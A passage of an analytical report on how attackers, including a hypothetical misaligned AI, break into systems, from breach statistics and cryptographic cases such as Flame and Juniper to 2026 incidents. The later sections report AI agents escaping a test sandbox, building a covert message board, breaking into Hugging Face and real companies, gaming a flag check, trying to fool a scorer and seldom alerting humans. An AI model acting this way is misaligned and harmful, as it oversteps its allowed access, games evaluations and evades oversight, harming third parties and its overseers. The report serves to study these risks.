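This falls to 5% when p is about 0.7%, so a true share much above 0.7% would be surprising. But if investigators recognised only one case in ten, the limit would rise to about 7%, and if they recognised none, the data would set no limit. The calculation treats Mandiant's clients as a random sample of victims, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

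Breach statistics can miss secret decryption, so they can only weakly support the claim that cryptanalysis is rare or impractical. This gap does much less to weaken the claim that attackers don't *need* cryptanalysis. Even if eavesdroppers had secretly decrypted the traffic of another 22,000 companies, intruders would still have got into thousands by exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and using stolen passwords. A misaligned AI could use the same methods.

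It also matters less for some aims than for others. An AI that wanted to read messages might never be noticed, but getting computing power, money or copies of itself would require acting on other people's machines. The resulting bills, missing funds and strange programs would eventually give somebody a reason to investigate.

### Attackers who were nearly all human

Breach reports give each method's share of successes, which is different from how well it works. If attackers try method i a total of nᵢ times and succeed with probability sᵢ, its share of breaches is

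nᵢsᵢ / (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …).

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to exploit software flaws and 3% succeed, causing 30 breaches. They also send 100,000 phishing messages, of which 0.015% succeed, causing 15 more. Exploitation would account for twice as many breaches as phishing, even though each exploitation attempt was 200 times as likely to succeed as a phishing message. An AI deciding what to try would need to know the success rate and the resources required per attempt, and each method's share of breaches shows neither.

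The problem is worse for cryptanalysis. So few people can attempt it that the number of attempts is close to zero, and its share of breaches would be too, even if capable attackers succeeded fairly often. AI could quickly change the number of attempts.

Most of the attackers in the data are after money. In Verizon's dataset, organised criminals are the largest group of outside attackers, and state-affiliated groups account for close to 15% of breaches. The two reports contain almost no information about attackers with an AI's skills and costs. Mandiant saw attackers using AI for research, deception and writing malicious software, but it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

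Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups that misused its models between March 2025 and February 2026. They asked for help with a median of 15 attack techniques each. Of the requests about gaining initial access, 44% concerned phishing and 32% concerned exploiting software flaws. Most of the techniques were old. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or attack tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

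AI help with phishing doesn't seem to have made it more successful against organisations, since phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may give weak attackers better English without fooling more employees. The formula above allows another explanation, that phishing and exploitation both grew but the growth isn't visible in their shares. The Anthropic data can't reveal much interest in cryptanalysis, even if it existed, because Anthropic sorts requests by the same MITRE catalogue.

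All of this evidence is limited because it ends in 2025, with Verizon's cases stopping in October and Mandiant's in December. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that alarmed the security industry. If newer models find and exploit software flaws faster than people can, these statistics should first show a further rise in exploited flaws, which were already the largest category.

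## Past attacks that exploited weak cryptography

Breach reports could easily miss a broken cipher, so a harder test of Shamir's maxim is to look for its best counterexamples, cases where weak cryptography gave an attacker something valuable. The six that stand out range from a forged Microsoft certificate that took real cryptanalysis to a Microsoft signing key that the intruders had somehow obtained.

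| Case | What failed | How firm the account is |
|---|---|---|
| Flame, found in 2012 | The mathematics of an outdated hash function | Forgery proved; authorship alleged |
| 1024-bit key exchange, 2015 | The mathematics, for anyone with a large state's budget | Cost estimated; actual use only inferred |
| Juniper firewalls, 2012–2015 | The implementation: a sabotaged random-number generator | Sabotage confirmed; culprit unknown |
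| LuBian, 2020 | The implementation: guessable wallet keys | Weak keys shown; cause of the loss disputed |
| Ascension, 2024 | The choice of cipher: an obsolete one still in use | A senator's allegation |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Custody of a signing key | Forged logins confirmed; source of the key unknown |

### A forged Microsoft certificate

Flame was espionage software that Iran's computer emergency team and two security labs found in May 2012, mostly on machines in Iran. It logged keystrokes and could record from microphones and webcams. Fillinger and Stevens describe in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* how Flame spread by impersonating Windows Update. An infected machine intercepted update requests from other computers on its local network and sent them a patch that contained Flame. The patch had a valid signature, with a certificate that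 traced back to Microsoft.

The makers of Flame forged that certificate by attacking MD5, a hash function with a 128-bit digest. A signature covers only the digest, so two documents with the same digest share a signature. Matching one particular digest by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. An attacker who can choose both documents is likely to find a match after only about 2⁶⁴, because N random digests form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2¹²⁸. In 2004, cryptographers found a much faster method. A later version let the attacker write two different beginnings and then add random-looking filler until the digests matched.

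Flame's makers used this to prepare two certificates, one that looked innocuous and one that could sign Windows software. They got a Microsoft licensing service to sign the innocuous one and copied the signature to the other.

Fillinger and Stevens estimate that each match took about 2^49.3 steps, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. Finishing in three days would take about 560 cores, which a university group could manage, though the forgers probably needed many attempts. The necessary skill was harder to find than the computing power. In 2012, Marc Stevens said in a statement from CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, that the design "required world-class cryptanalysis". The later reconstruction confirms that the work took significant expertise, but the attack needed about 27 times as many steps as the best published method, and free tools for that method had been online since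 mid-2009.

The certificate still contains the telltale filler, so it was certainly forged. Malware analysts were nearly certain that a state was responsible. The claim that it was a joint American and Israeli operation comes from unnamed officials and experts in a *Washington Post* article.

Flame's forgery was cryptanalysis even on the narrow definition, and it gave the attackers a signature that every version of Windows trusted. But the attackers exploited MD5, a hash function that cryptographers had broken years earlier. Microsoft had been replacing MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked the licensing service. The forgery helped Flame spread within a network, but Flame had to be on one machine there before it could offer updates to the others.

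### One prime for many servers

An attacker who wants to read messages can attack the step in which two computers agree on a key. In the Diffie–Hellman method, a large prime p and a number g are public. One side picks a secret a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other picks a secret b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ, which becomes the key.

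With p = 23 and g = 5, the secrets 7 and 3 produce the messages 17 and 10, and both sides get 14. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and 10 has to recover one of the secrets to find 14. That takes seconds with a prime this small, but it becomes extremely hard as the prime grows.

Most of the work depends only on p, however, and many servers use the same few primes. An attacker can do one enormous calculation for a popular prime and then quickly break each connection that uses it. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues demonstrated this attack, known as Logjam, on the most common 512-bit prime. They estimated that an academic team could break a 768-bit prime and that a state could break a 1024-bit one. Breaking the most common 1024-bit prime would expose connections to 18% of the million most popular secure web domains. Breaking a second prime would expose connections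 to 66% of VPN servers, which provide encrypted links into private networks, and 26% of the servers that administrators control through SSH, an encrypted remote login.

A machine that could break one such prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars, according to the team's summary, reposted on Seenthis as *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*. In RAND's scheme, only a top-priority state operation has that much money. The machine could still be good value for an intelligence agency. If it cost $300 million and was used to read 100 million connections, each would cost $3. For an attacker trying to get into one company, almost any other method would be cheaper.

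The cost estimate is good evidence that a state could build the machine, but the evidence that one did is weaker. Adrian and colleagues thought that leaked documents about attacks on VPNs by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, were "consistent with" such a break, but an agency could also read VPN traffic by stealing keys or tampering with the equipment. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* says only that 1024-bit primes "may plausibly" be within a state's range and that the NSA "may already be exploiting" them.

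### Predictable random numbers

In December 2015, the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its NetScreen VPN devices. The change was little more than a different constant in the random-number generator, but it allowed a knowledgeable attacker to decrypt VPN connections.

Secret keys begin as random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Juniper's generator was Dual EC, which the NSA designed and NIST standardised. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a whole number is easy but recovering the number from the result is very hard. The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of a coordinate of the point sQ, then uses sP to calculate its next secret number. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ.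 Multiplying the output point by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret number and therefore everything the generator will produce afterwards. The output omits two bytes of the coordinate, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Without d, an attacker would have to solve the hard problem that protects elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened at Juniper from dozens of versions of its software. Juniper adopted Dual EC in 2008 with its own Q, a year after two Microsoft researchers had shown that whoever chose the points might know d. Juniper later said that a second generator disguised the output, but a programming mistake kept that generator from ever running in the default configuration. The same 2008 release lengthened a random value, which the devices send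 unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, enough for the attack, which needs about 26. In 2012, somebody replaced Juniper's Q in the source code.

To test the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the devices, installed a Q for which they knew d, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic. This confirmed the weakness, but nobody has publicly established who changed the constant, whether the intruders read any customer's traffic, or whether anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q.

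The decryption takes little compute. It was harder to get write access to a security company's source code, know what to change, and be in a position to record the traffic of interesting customers. Those requirements suggest that a state was responsible but don't prove it. By April 2013 somebody had also added an ordinary backdoor alongside the mathematical one, by inserting a fixed password that gave administrator access to the same product.

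The LuBian case involved a much cruder failure of randomness. LuBian was a bitcoin mining pool, an operation whose computers earn new coins, with facilities in China and Iran. In *Update #7*, Reitter (2024) found that a group of wallets closely tied to it had signing keys with only 32 bits of unpredictability. The keys should have been infeasible to guess, but there were only about 4.3 billion possibilities. Reitter estimated that a gaming computer could try them all in a few days, and at 17,000 guesses a second the search would take three. About 50,700 bitcoin, worth at least $1.32 billion, left these wallets on 28 December 2020.

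Arkham (2025), a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, put the full loss at 127,426 bitcoin, then worth $3.5 billion, and was the first to report it as a theft. It found 1,516 small transactions in which LuBian sent messages asking the hacker to return the money. Arkham described the guessable keys only as a possible cause.

The US government later obtained the coins. In a court filing, the US Department of Justice says it holds about 127,271 bitcoin, which it wants to keep as the proceeds of crime. According to Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025), a Chinese state agency accused the United States of the original theft, arguing that ordinary criminals would not have left the coins untouched for so long. Prosecutors have declined to explain how the government got the coins. In Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces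 Questions in Court* (2026), an analyst at the research firm TRM Labs said it was still unclear whether the loss was "a hack, an internal theft, or a government operation".

According to CryptoSlate's *No credible evidence US government hacked Chinese Bitcoin wallets*, the analysis firm Elliptic matched the addresses in the American filing to the group with weak keys. This confirms the missing coins were poorly protected. It doesn't show that the thief guessed the keys, because the addresses would also match if an employee had copied them.

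Other thefts make guessing plausible. Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025), from the research group that published Reitter's work, identified more than 227,000 other wallets whose keys came from a similarly weak generator. Unknown people had emptied them, mostly between December 2023 and January 2025, though the sums were small. *Biased Nonce Sense* describes earlier failures, including an Android bug blamed for bitcoin thefts in 2013. In 2015, a wallet app gave different users the same key because the website that supplied its random numbers had begun returning a redirect notice instead.

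This kind of theft would appeal to a misaligned AI that wanted money, because it needs no login, foothold or accomplice, and the public ledger shows which guessed keys control money. But the supply of weak wallets is limited, and other thieves are looking for them too. Someone had already emptied the wallets in Reitter's study when the researchers found them, so an AI would have to wait for the next badly made wallet and empty it before anyone else did.

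### An obsolete cipher and a missing key

In the 2024 breach of Ascension, an American hospital operator, weak cryptography mattered only after the intruders were inside. A contractor clicked on a phishing link on a laptop, and the intruders spread from there into the network, gained administrator rights and sent ransomware to thousands of computers, CyberScoop reports. The attack compromised the personal information of 5.6 million people, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ron Wyden asks FTC to investigate Microsoft for enabling Ascension ransomware attack*.

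Senator Ron Wyden (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission to hold Microsoft responsible. The Record reports that Wyden's office concluded the intruders gained privileged accounts by "Kerberoasting", which means guessing the passwords behind Kerberos tickets. Any ordinary user can request a ticket for a service, and Windows encrypts part of it with a key made from the service account's password. An intruder can copy the ticket and test guesses on another machine, where no lockout applies. Wyden blamed Microsoft for still supporting RC4, a cipher from the 1980s, by default. RC4 makes guessing faster because Windows makes its key from the password in one quick step, while the newer method repeats a calculation thousands of times.

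A computer that tests a billion guesses a second could try every password of eight lower-case letters in three and a half minutes. If each guess took 4,000 times as long, the same search would take nearly ten days. A random password of 14 lower-case letters would take up to 2,000 years to find even at the faster rate. The old cipher therefore greatly increases the risk only for weak passwords.

Ordinary criminals have the means to carry out this attack, and Mandiant's figures show that they do. Its role at Ascension is less certain, because the account comes from a senator who was making a case against Microsoft.

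In 2023, Storm-0558, an espionage group linked to China, broke into Microsoft's email service. It used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to make login tokens that the service accepted, so the attack did not depend on a weak cipher or password. The intrusion reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion (CSRB)*.

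It is unclear how the group got the key. Microsoft said in September 2023 that the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft corrected that account six months later. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* quotes the finding of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, that Microsoft had not determined where the key came from.

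Theft is by far the most likely explanation, but it is a presumption, because nobody can tell from the tokens whether Storm-0558 stole the key or calculated it. Calculating it would probably have required a secret mathematical advance, and there's no sign of one here. The group's later behaviour also suggests that it wasn't committed to sophisticated methods. According to Lawfare, Microsoft blocked the forged tokens and then saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

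### Old weaknesses and their price

Only the 1024-bit attack clearly needed a state's budget, and nobody has shown that it took place. Flame needed rare expertise more than money. The Juniper and Storm-0558 intruders needed something from inside a major supplier, which is hard to get but takes access rather than mathematics. A competent criminal could have carried out the attacks on LuBian's keys and Ascension's passwords.

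Bad randomness recurs in these six cases, and so does old cryptography that stays in use after experts have condemned it, as MD5 and RC4 did. This fits the finding of Lazar, Chen and colleagues that most cryptographic vulnerabilities came from misuse of the libraries. But the six cases were chosen for being remarkable, so they can't show how common either weakness is.

In every case except Storm-0558, where the cause is unknown, the remedy was public before the attack. Microsoft could have retired MD5 from one more service, and server owners could have used larger primes. Weak cryptography of this sort is like a known vulnerability in unpatched software. A misaligned AI could exploit it without discovering new mathematics, by reading the published research and searching patiently for systems that still lack the remedy.

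### Why the public record is incomplete

These attacks took years to become public. Flame had been active for at least two years, and perhaps five, when investigators found it. Juniper shipped the altered constant for more than three years. LuBian's loss went unreported for four and a half years, even though every transaction was on a public ledger.

Researchers could study Flame because the malware carried its forged certificate with it, but eavesdropping leaves no such evidence. Testing would not have exposed Juniper's altered generator, because only someone who knew the secret value d could tell its output from the original's. Juniper says it found the change by reviewing its own code.

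Intelligence agencies also have a reason to keep their best methods out of malware, which victims may capture. When Flame was discovered, the cryptographer Matt Blaze said he could not think of another example, outside espionage and war, of attackers using unpublished cryptanalysis in a real operation. He added, in remarks reported by Network Computing, that he would expect intelligence agencies to be "very reluctant" to expose a new technique that way. On this view, Flame's makers used a method they were willing to expose, and their better methods are missing from the public record.

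Fillinger and Stevens give a reason to doubt this. No public technique then existed for recognising such a forgery from the certificate alone, so Flame's makers had little reason to hold back a better attack and may just have wanted one that worked. An anonymous reviewer of the paper added that, with enough computing power, the makers could have skipped the mathematics and found a match by a general search of about 2^64.85 steps. That is roughly 48,000 times the work of the attack they used, or nearly two billion core-hours. Their decision to design an attack that needed less computation suggests that they didn't have that much to spare.

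This inference covers one team more than a decade ago. It doesn't show what other agencies could do or what the same one can do now. Fillinger and Stevens believed that nobody had previously reverse-engineered a non-academic cryptanalytic attack from a real operation, so outsiders were judging intelligence agencies' secret abilities from a single certificate.

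## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Nearly all the intruders in the breach reports and the older cases were people, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. The agents had gotten out of their sandbox while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack.

This is the best-documented case of AI agents breaking into a system against their operators' wishes, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and two outside research groups have published accounts of it. OpenAI's technical report, the fullest account, describes exposed credentials, software flaws and a service with no login, but no step that defeated a cipher or a signature scheme.

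### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must exploit it to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network.

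Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model.

The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They also used the service to message each other. The messaging began in May, during training, when an agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, but agents started a new message board two days later. According to METR, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 of them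 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 July, an agent found the access tokens of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, an agent used Hugging Face's upload system to publish a malicious dataset. Opening it caused one of the company's workers, the programs that process uploaded data, to disclose private files that included credentials. That afternoon, another flaw let an agent run its own commands on a worker. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several clusters, groups of machines that a company manages together.

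The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's replay of the attack, contains 17,613 actions over five days, or more than two a minute. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. A human intruder might have given up, but retrying took the agents little effort, and nobody at OpenAI was watching them closely enough to intervene.

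### The footholds

OpenAI's report describes seven kinds of weakness that the agents exploited:

| Weakness | Where it was | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| A credential shared among workloads | OpenAI's package service | A message board and, in June, a starting point for administrator access |
| Zero-days | The same package service | Internet access, administrator access and a signing key |
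| Credentials already exposed in public | Hugging Face and an unnamed storage service | Permission to upload files, and a place to keep tools and stolen data |
| An application with no login | A program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | A machine with open internet access from which to attack |
| Flaws in data processing | Hugging Face's workers | Private files and credentials, then control of the workers |
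| A known operating-system flaw | OpenAI's own servers, on 19 July | Control of a machine underneath the package service |
| Stolen signing keys | Hugging Face's storage system and OpenAI's package service | Login tokens that both systems accepted as genuine |

The last two rows mostly cover what the agents did after they had a foothold. The attack on OpenAI's own servers was also separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

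Once the agents controlled a worker, they made much of their progress with credentials they found, as some of the intruders in Mandiant's cases did. They collected keys to cloud accounts, code repositories and Hugging Face's messaging system. They also found a VPN key on the company's systems and used it to add the Modal machine to the private network, so they didn't have to break the VPN's encryption.

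Software flaws mattered just as much. The agents exploited at least four zero-days in the package service between 26 June and 13 July, and OpenAI (2026), in its first public account, also described some of the flaws on Hugging Face's side as zero-days. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. OpenAI's models found some of those during the clean-up, so the agents may not have exploited all eight. Google counted 90 zero-days in all of 2025, so four in one product is a lot, and zero-days may be much less scarce for AI attackers than they have been for people.

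The agents could not have followed this route with exposed passwords alone. The 14 tokens let them upload files to Hugging Face without opening their own accounts, and OpenAI has seen no sign that they managed to open any. But to take control of the workers, they also needed flaws in the software that processed the uploads.

Deceiving people played almost no part in the break-in. One agent discovered that it could send email from the Modal machine, and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked for consent on the message board, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. METR points out that the agents were already using a machine they had broken into, so it was odd for them to object to this. The agents also deceived people in smaller ways. One gave a malicious code change a bland description, and another requested access to a dataset through the stolen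 account that looked most established. One veto is weak evidence that other AI agents would avoid deceiving people.

### The steps that touched cryptography

A signed login token identifies its holder, for example as an administrator. The agents repeatedly obtained tokens they had no right to, by exploiting a faulty check and by stealing keys.

On 26 June, agents gave the package service a fake administrator's token with an invalid signature. A flaw in how the service renewed tokens made it issue a replacement with administrator rights and a valid signature. The signature scheme was sound, and a proper check would have exposed the fake. This was the third of the four ways cryptographic protection fails, a missing or misapplied check, and a software change fixed it.

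The agents made the later tokens with stolen keys, so the signatures were valid from the start. On 12 July, an agent used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to make a token, then downloaded a 731-megabyte private file. The next day, agents used a zero-day to run their own code inside OpenAI's package service, copied its signing key and made themselves an administrator's token.

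OpenAI identifies the signature on that token as RS256, a standard based on RSA. Breaking it by cryptanalysis would probably have meant factoring a very large number, but the agents could read the key on a server they already controlled. This case fits Shamir's maxim that intruders typically bypass cryptography.

The stolen key still worked after the attack on Hugging Face ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found an encrypted copy that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the package service. The material needed to decrypt it and code for making tokens were there too. The new agents used all three to get administrator access again. Because they could make a new token at any time, they didn't need to keep a program hidden on the server.

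Unlike Microsoft after the Storm-0558 intrusion, OpenAI was able to trace how the intruders got its key.

OpenAI's report says that some agents downloaded and "decrypted" secrets taken from Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain how. Most likely, other agents had encrypted the secrets before posting them in public, as they did with a stolen 16-megabyte archive, so the passage is probably not evidence of codebreaking.

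The flags in the test also relied on cryptography. ExploitGym uses a keyed hash to calculate each flag from details of the task and a secret value called a seed. The flag should be impossible to predict without the seed. The agents worked out that the test used the default seed, which was public, so they could calculate the flag for any task without breaking the hash. Leaving a default seed in place is a misconfiguration, much like leaving the manufacturer's password on a router.

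On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another on the message board and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to publish verification keys and sign important messages to protect themselves. METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents by the end of the day. It also found an agent that seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature, a mistake similar to the one the package service made in June.

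None of the published accounts describes an attempt at cryptanalysis. The incident therefore shows that these agents didn't need it, but not whether they could have done it.

### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The two percentages imply that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

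(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A persistent agent with an impossible task and a large budget will try many things, eventually including some its operators never considered.

Training had encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents increasingly cheated and probed the surrounding systems during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to get the original, copied it and received a reward.

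The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said the agents wanted the test's solutions, and its technical report still describes the attack mainly in those terms. But the agents had been able to calculate every flag since soon after the message board began. According to METR, their main problem was that they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject any improperly obtained flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

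METR's evidence for this comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Both accounts are therefore partly right, but METR's better explains why the attack continued after the agents had the answers.

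The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face to get around a check on how they had obtained a flag, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They could have submitted the flags they had calculated and passed.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This behaviour is closer to the recklessness that Anthropic found in its own models than to the behaviour of an AI with lasting aims of its own. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from their experiments, apparently out of a general inclination to help the group.

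### What OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the day after agents first became administrators of the package service, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

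On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. Staff investigating the crash found an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and told the manufacturer about the flaw. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents used a different flaw to get back on the internet. Security leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

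These responses failed because they fixed individual flaws without stopping the agents that were looking for them. Fixing a flaw can stop an intruder who depends on it, but here thousands of new agents started with the same incentives, a few found another flaw, and others learned of it from the message board.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

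OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, nearly eight days after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker, and concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network. When OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, they contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already revoked two of them. The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI said in its first announcement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the July alert but leaves out how much linking the two investigations depended on Hugging Face.

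The delay is evidence about how long a misaligned AI could keep access it had gained. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and METR found that when they did try to conceal what they were doing, it was mostly from the scorer and other automated checks. An AI that was trying to avoid human investigators might have kept its access for longer.

### How well the accounts support each other

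Hugging Face and OpenAI worked from different evidence. Hugging Face had its own logs, and by 16 July it had described the main route: a malicious dataset, control of a worker, stolen credentials and movement into several clusters. It did not know which model was responsible, but suggested that it might be either a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. OpenAI later reached the same account from the agents' side. This agreement is the best reason to trust the list of footholds, because neither company relied entirely on the other's evidence.

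METR and Redwood Research add much less evidence about footholds, since they relied on the companies' timelines for technical details of the attack on Hugging Face. They instead contribute evidence about the agents' reasoning. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

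METR needed the models because the records were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR saw no sign that Sol lied about what it read, but said it might have missed such lies. METR also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the records, which would make their conduct look better than it was. About 7% of the records contained outputs that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer. The faked outputs that METR found were small and obvious, and the attack's effects on Hugging Face don't depend on them.

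Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR says the instructions clearly told the agents to use only the intended flaw. Without the full wording, outsiders can't tell whether something else in the prompt encouraged the agents to look further.

### A test with the safeguards reduced

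OpenAI's customers would not normally use agents set up this way. After the incident, the company reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and found that these could cut attempts to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are preliminary results from a company testing its own products. Even if they are right, a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attempts when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did.

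The missing safeguards affect how often agents attack more than which methods work. A filter that blocks hacking doesn't change how hard it is to use a leaked token or calculate an RSA key. So the incident is poor evidence about how often ordinary AI agents break into systems, but much better evidence about how a capable agent can break in once it decides to.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it held information they wanted. Breaking into a specific company is harder than breaking into whichever computer is easiest, but they still did it without cryptanalysis. However, Hugging Face's business requires it to open files from strangers, which let the agents send hostile data to its servers. An archive that accepts no outside files and gives few people access would offer far fewer such openings.

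## Other break-ins by AI agents, unintended and directed by people

OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own test records, and it found that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems. By September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Meta and Google had reported incidents too. People had also been directing AI agents to attack targets since at least 2025. In every account that describes how the agents got in, they exploited something ordinary: a weak password, a service with no login, a common web flaw, or a stranger's trust.

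### Four break-ins through an open path

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. AI agents did much of the searching and missed a batch of records. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR to review. It then scanned about 481 million records, including training runs, and found no other case as serious.

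All four incidents happened in hacking tests that Irregular, an outside firm, had built. Each test gave the model a fictional target and a flag to retrieve, and the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude used a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed zero-days to get online.

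Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one. In four runs, the model failed to get the flag from its assigned target, searched beyond it and found the real company's website. It broke into the company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, deleted an account and copied chat histories while still looking for its flag, the name of a fictional user.

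Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise that told the fictional company's new programmers to install a software package that didn't exist. The model published a package with that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and hid code in it to collect credentials from any machine that installed it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages to check them for malicious code. One firm's scanner leaked its own credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

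Writing the package was much easier for the model than getting an account to publish it. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number. It failed to find a free number or the money to buy one, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. By Anthropic's timeline, about 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions came between the first attempts to get an email address and the publication of the package.

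An internal research model was targeting a test machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanning about 9,000 other machines. It tried to break into several and succeeded with one company's application. The application's debug page, which programmers use to find errors, was open to the public and displayed credentials. The model also used SQL injection, a decades-old technique for getting a website to pass an intruder's commands to its database.

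The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. Between attempts, it got onto a stranger's machine, found a password in a file there, and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

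Anthropic says that in the three incidents it reported in July, Claude found no complex vulnerability and relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints (server addresses that answer requests from anyone). Because basic techniques were enough to get into these systems, the incidents don't show how much more the models could have done. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

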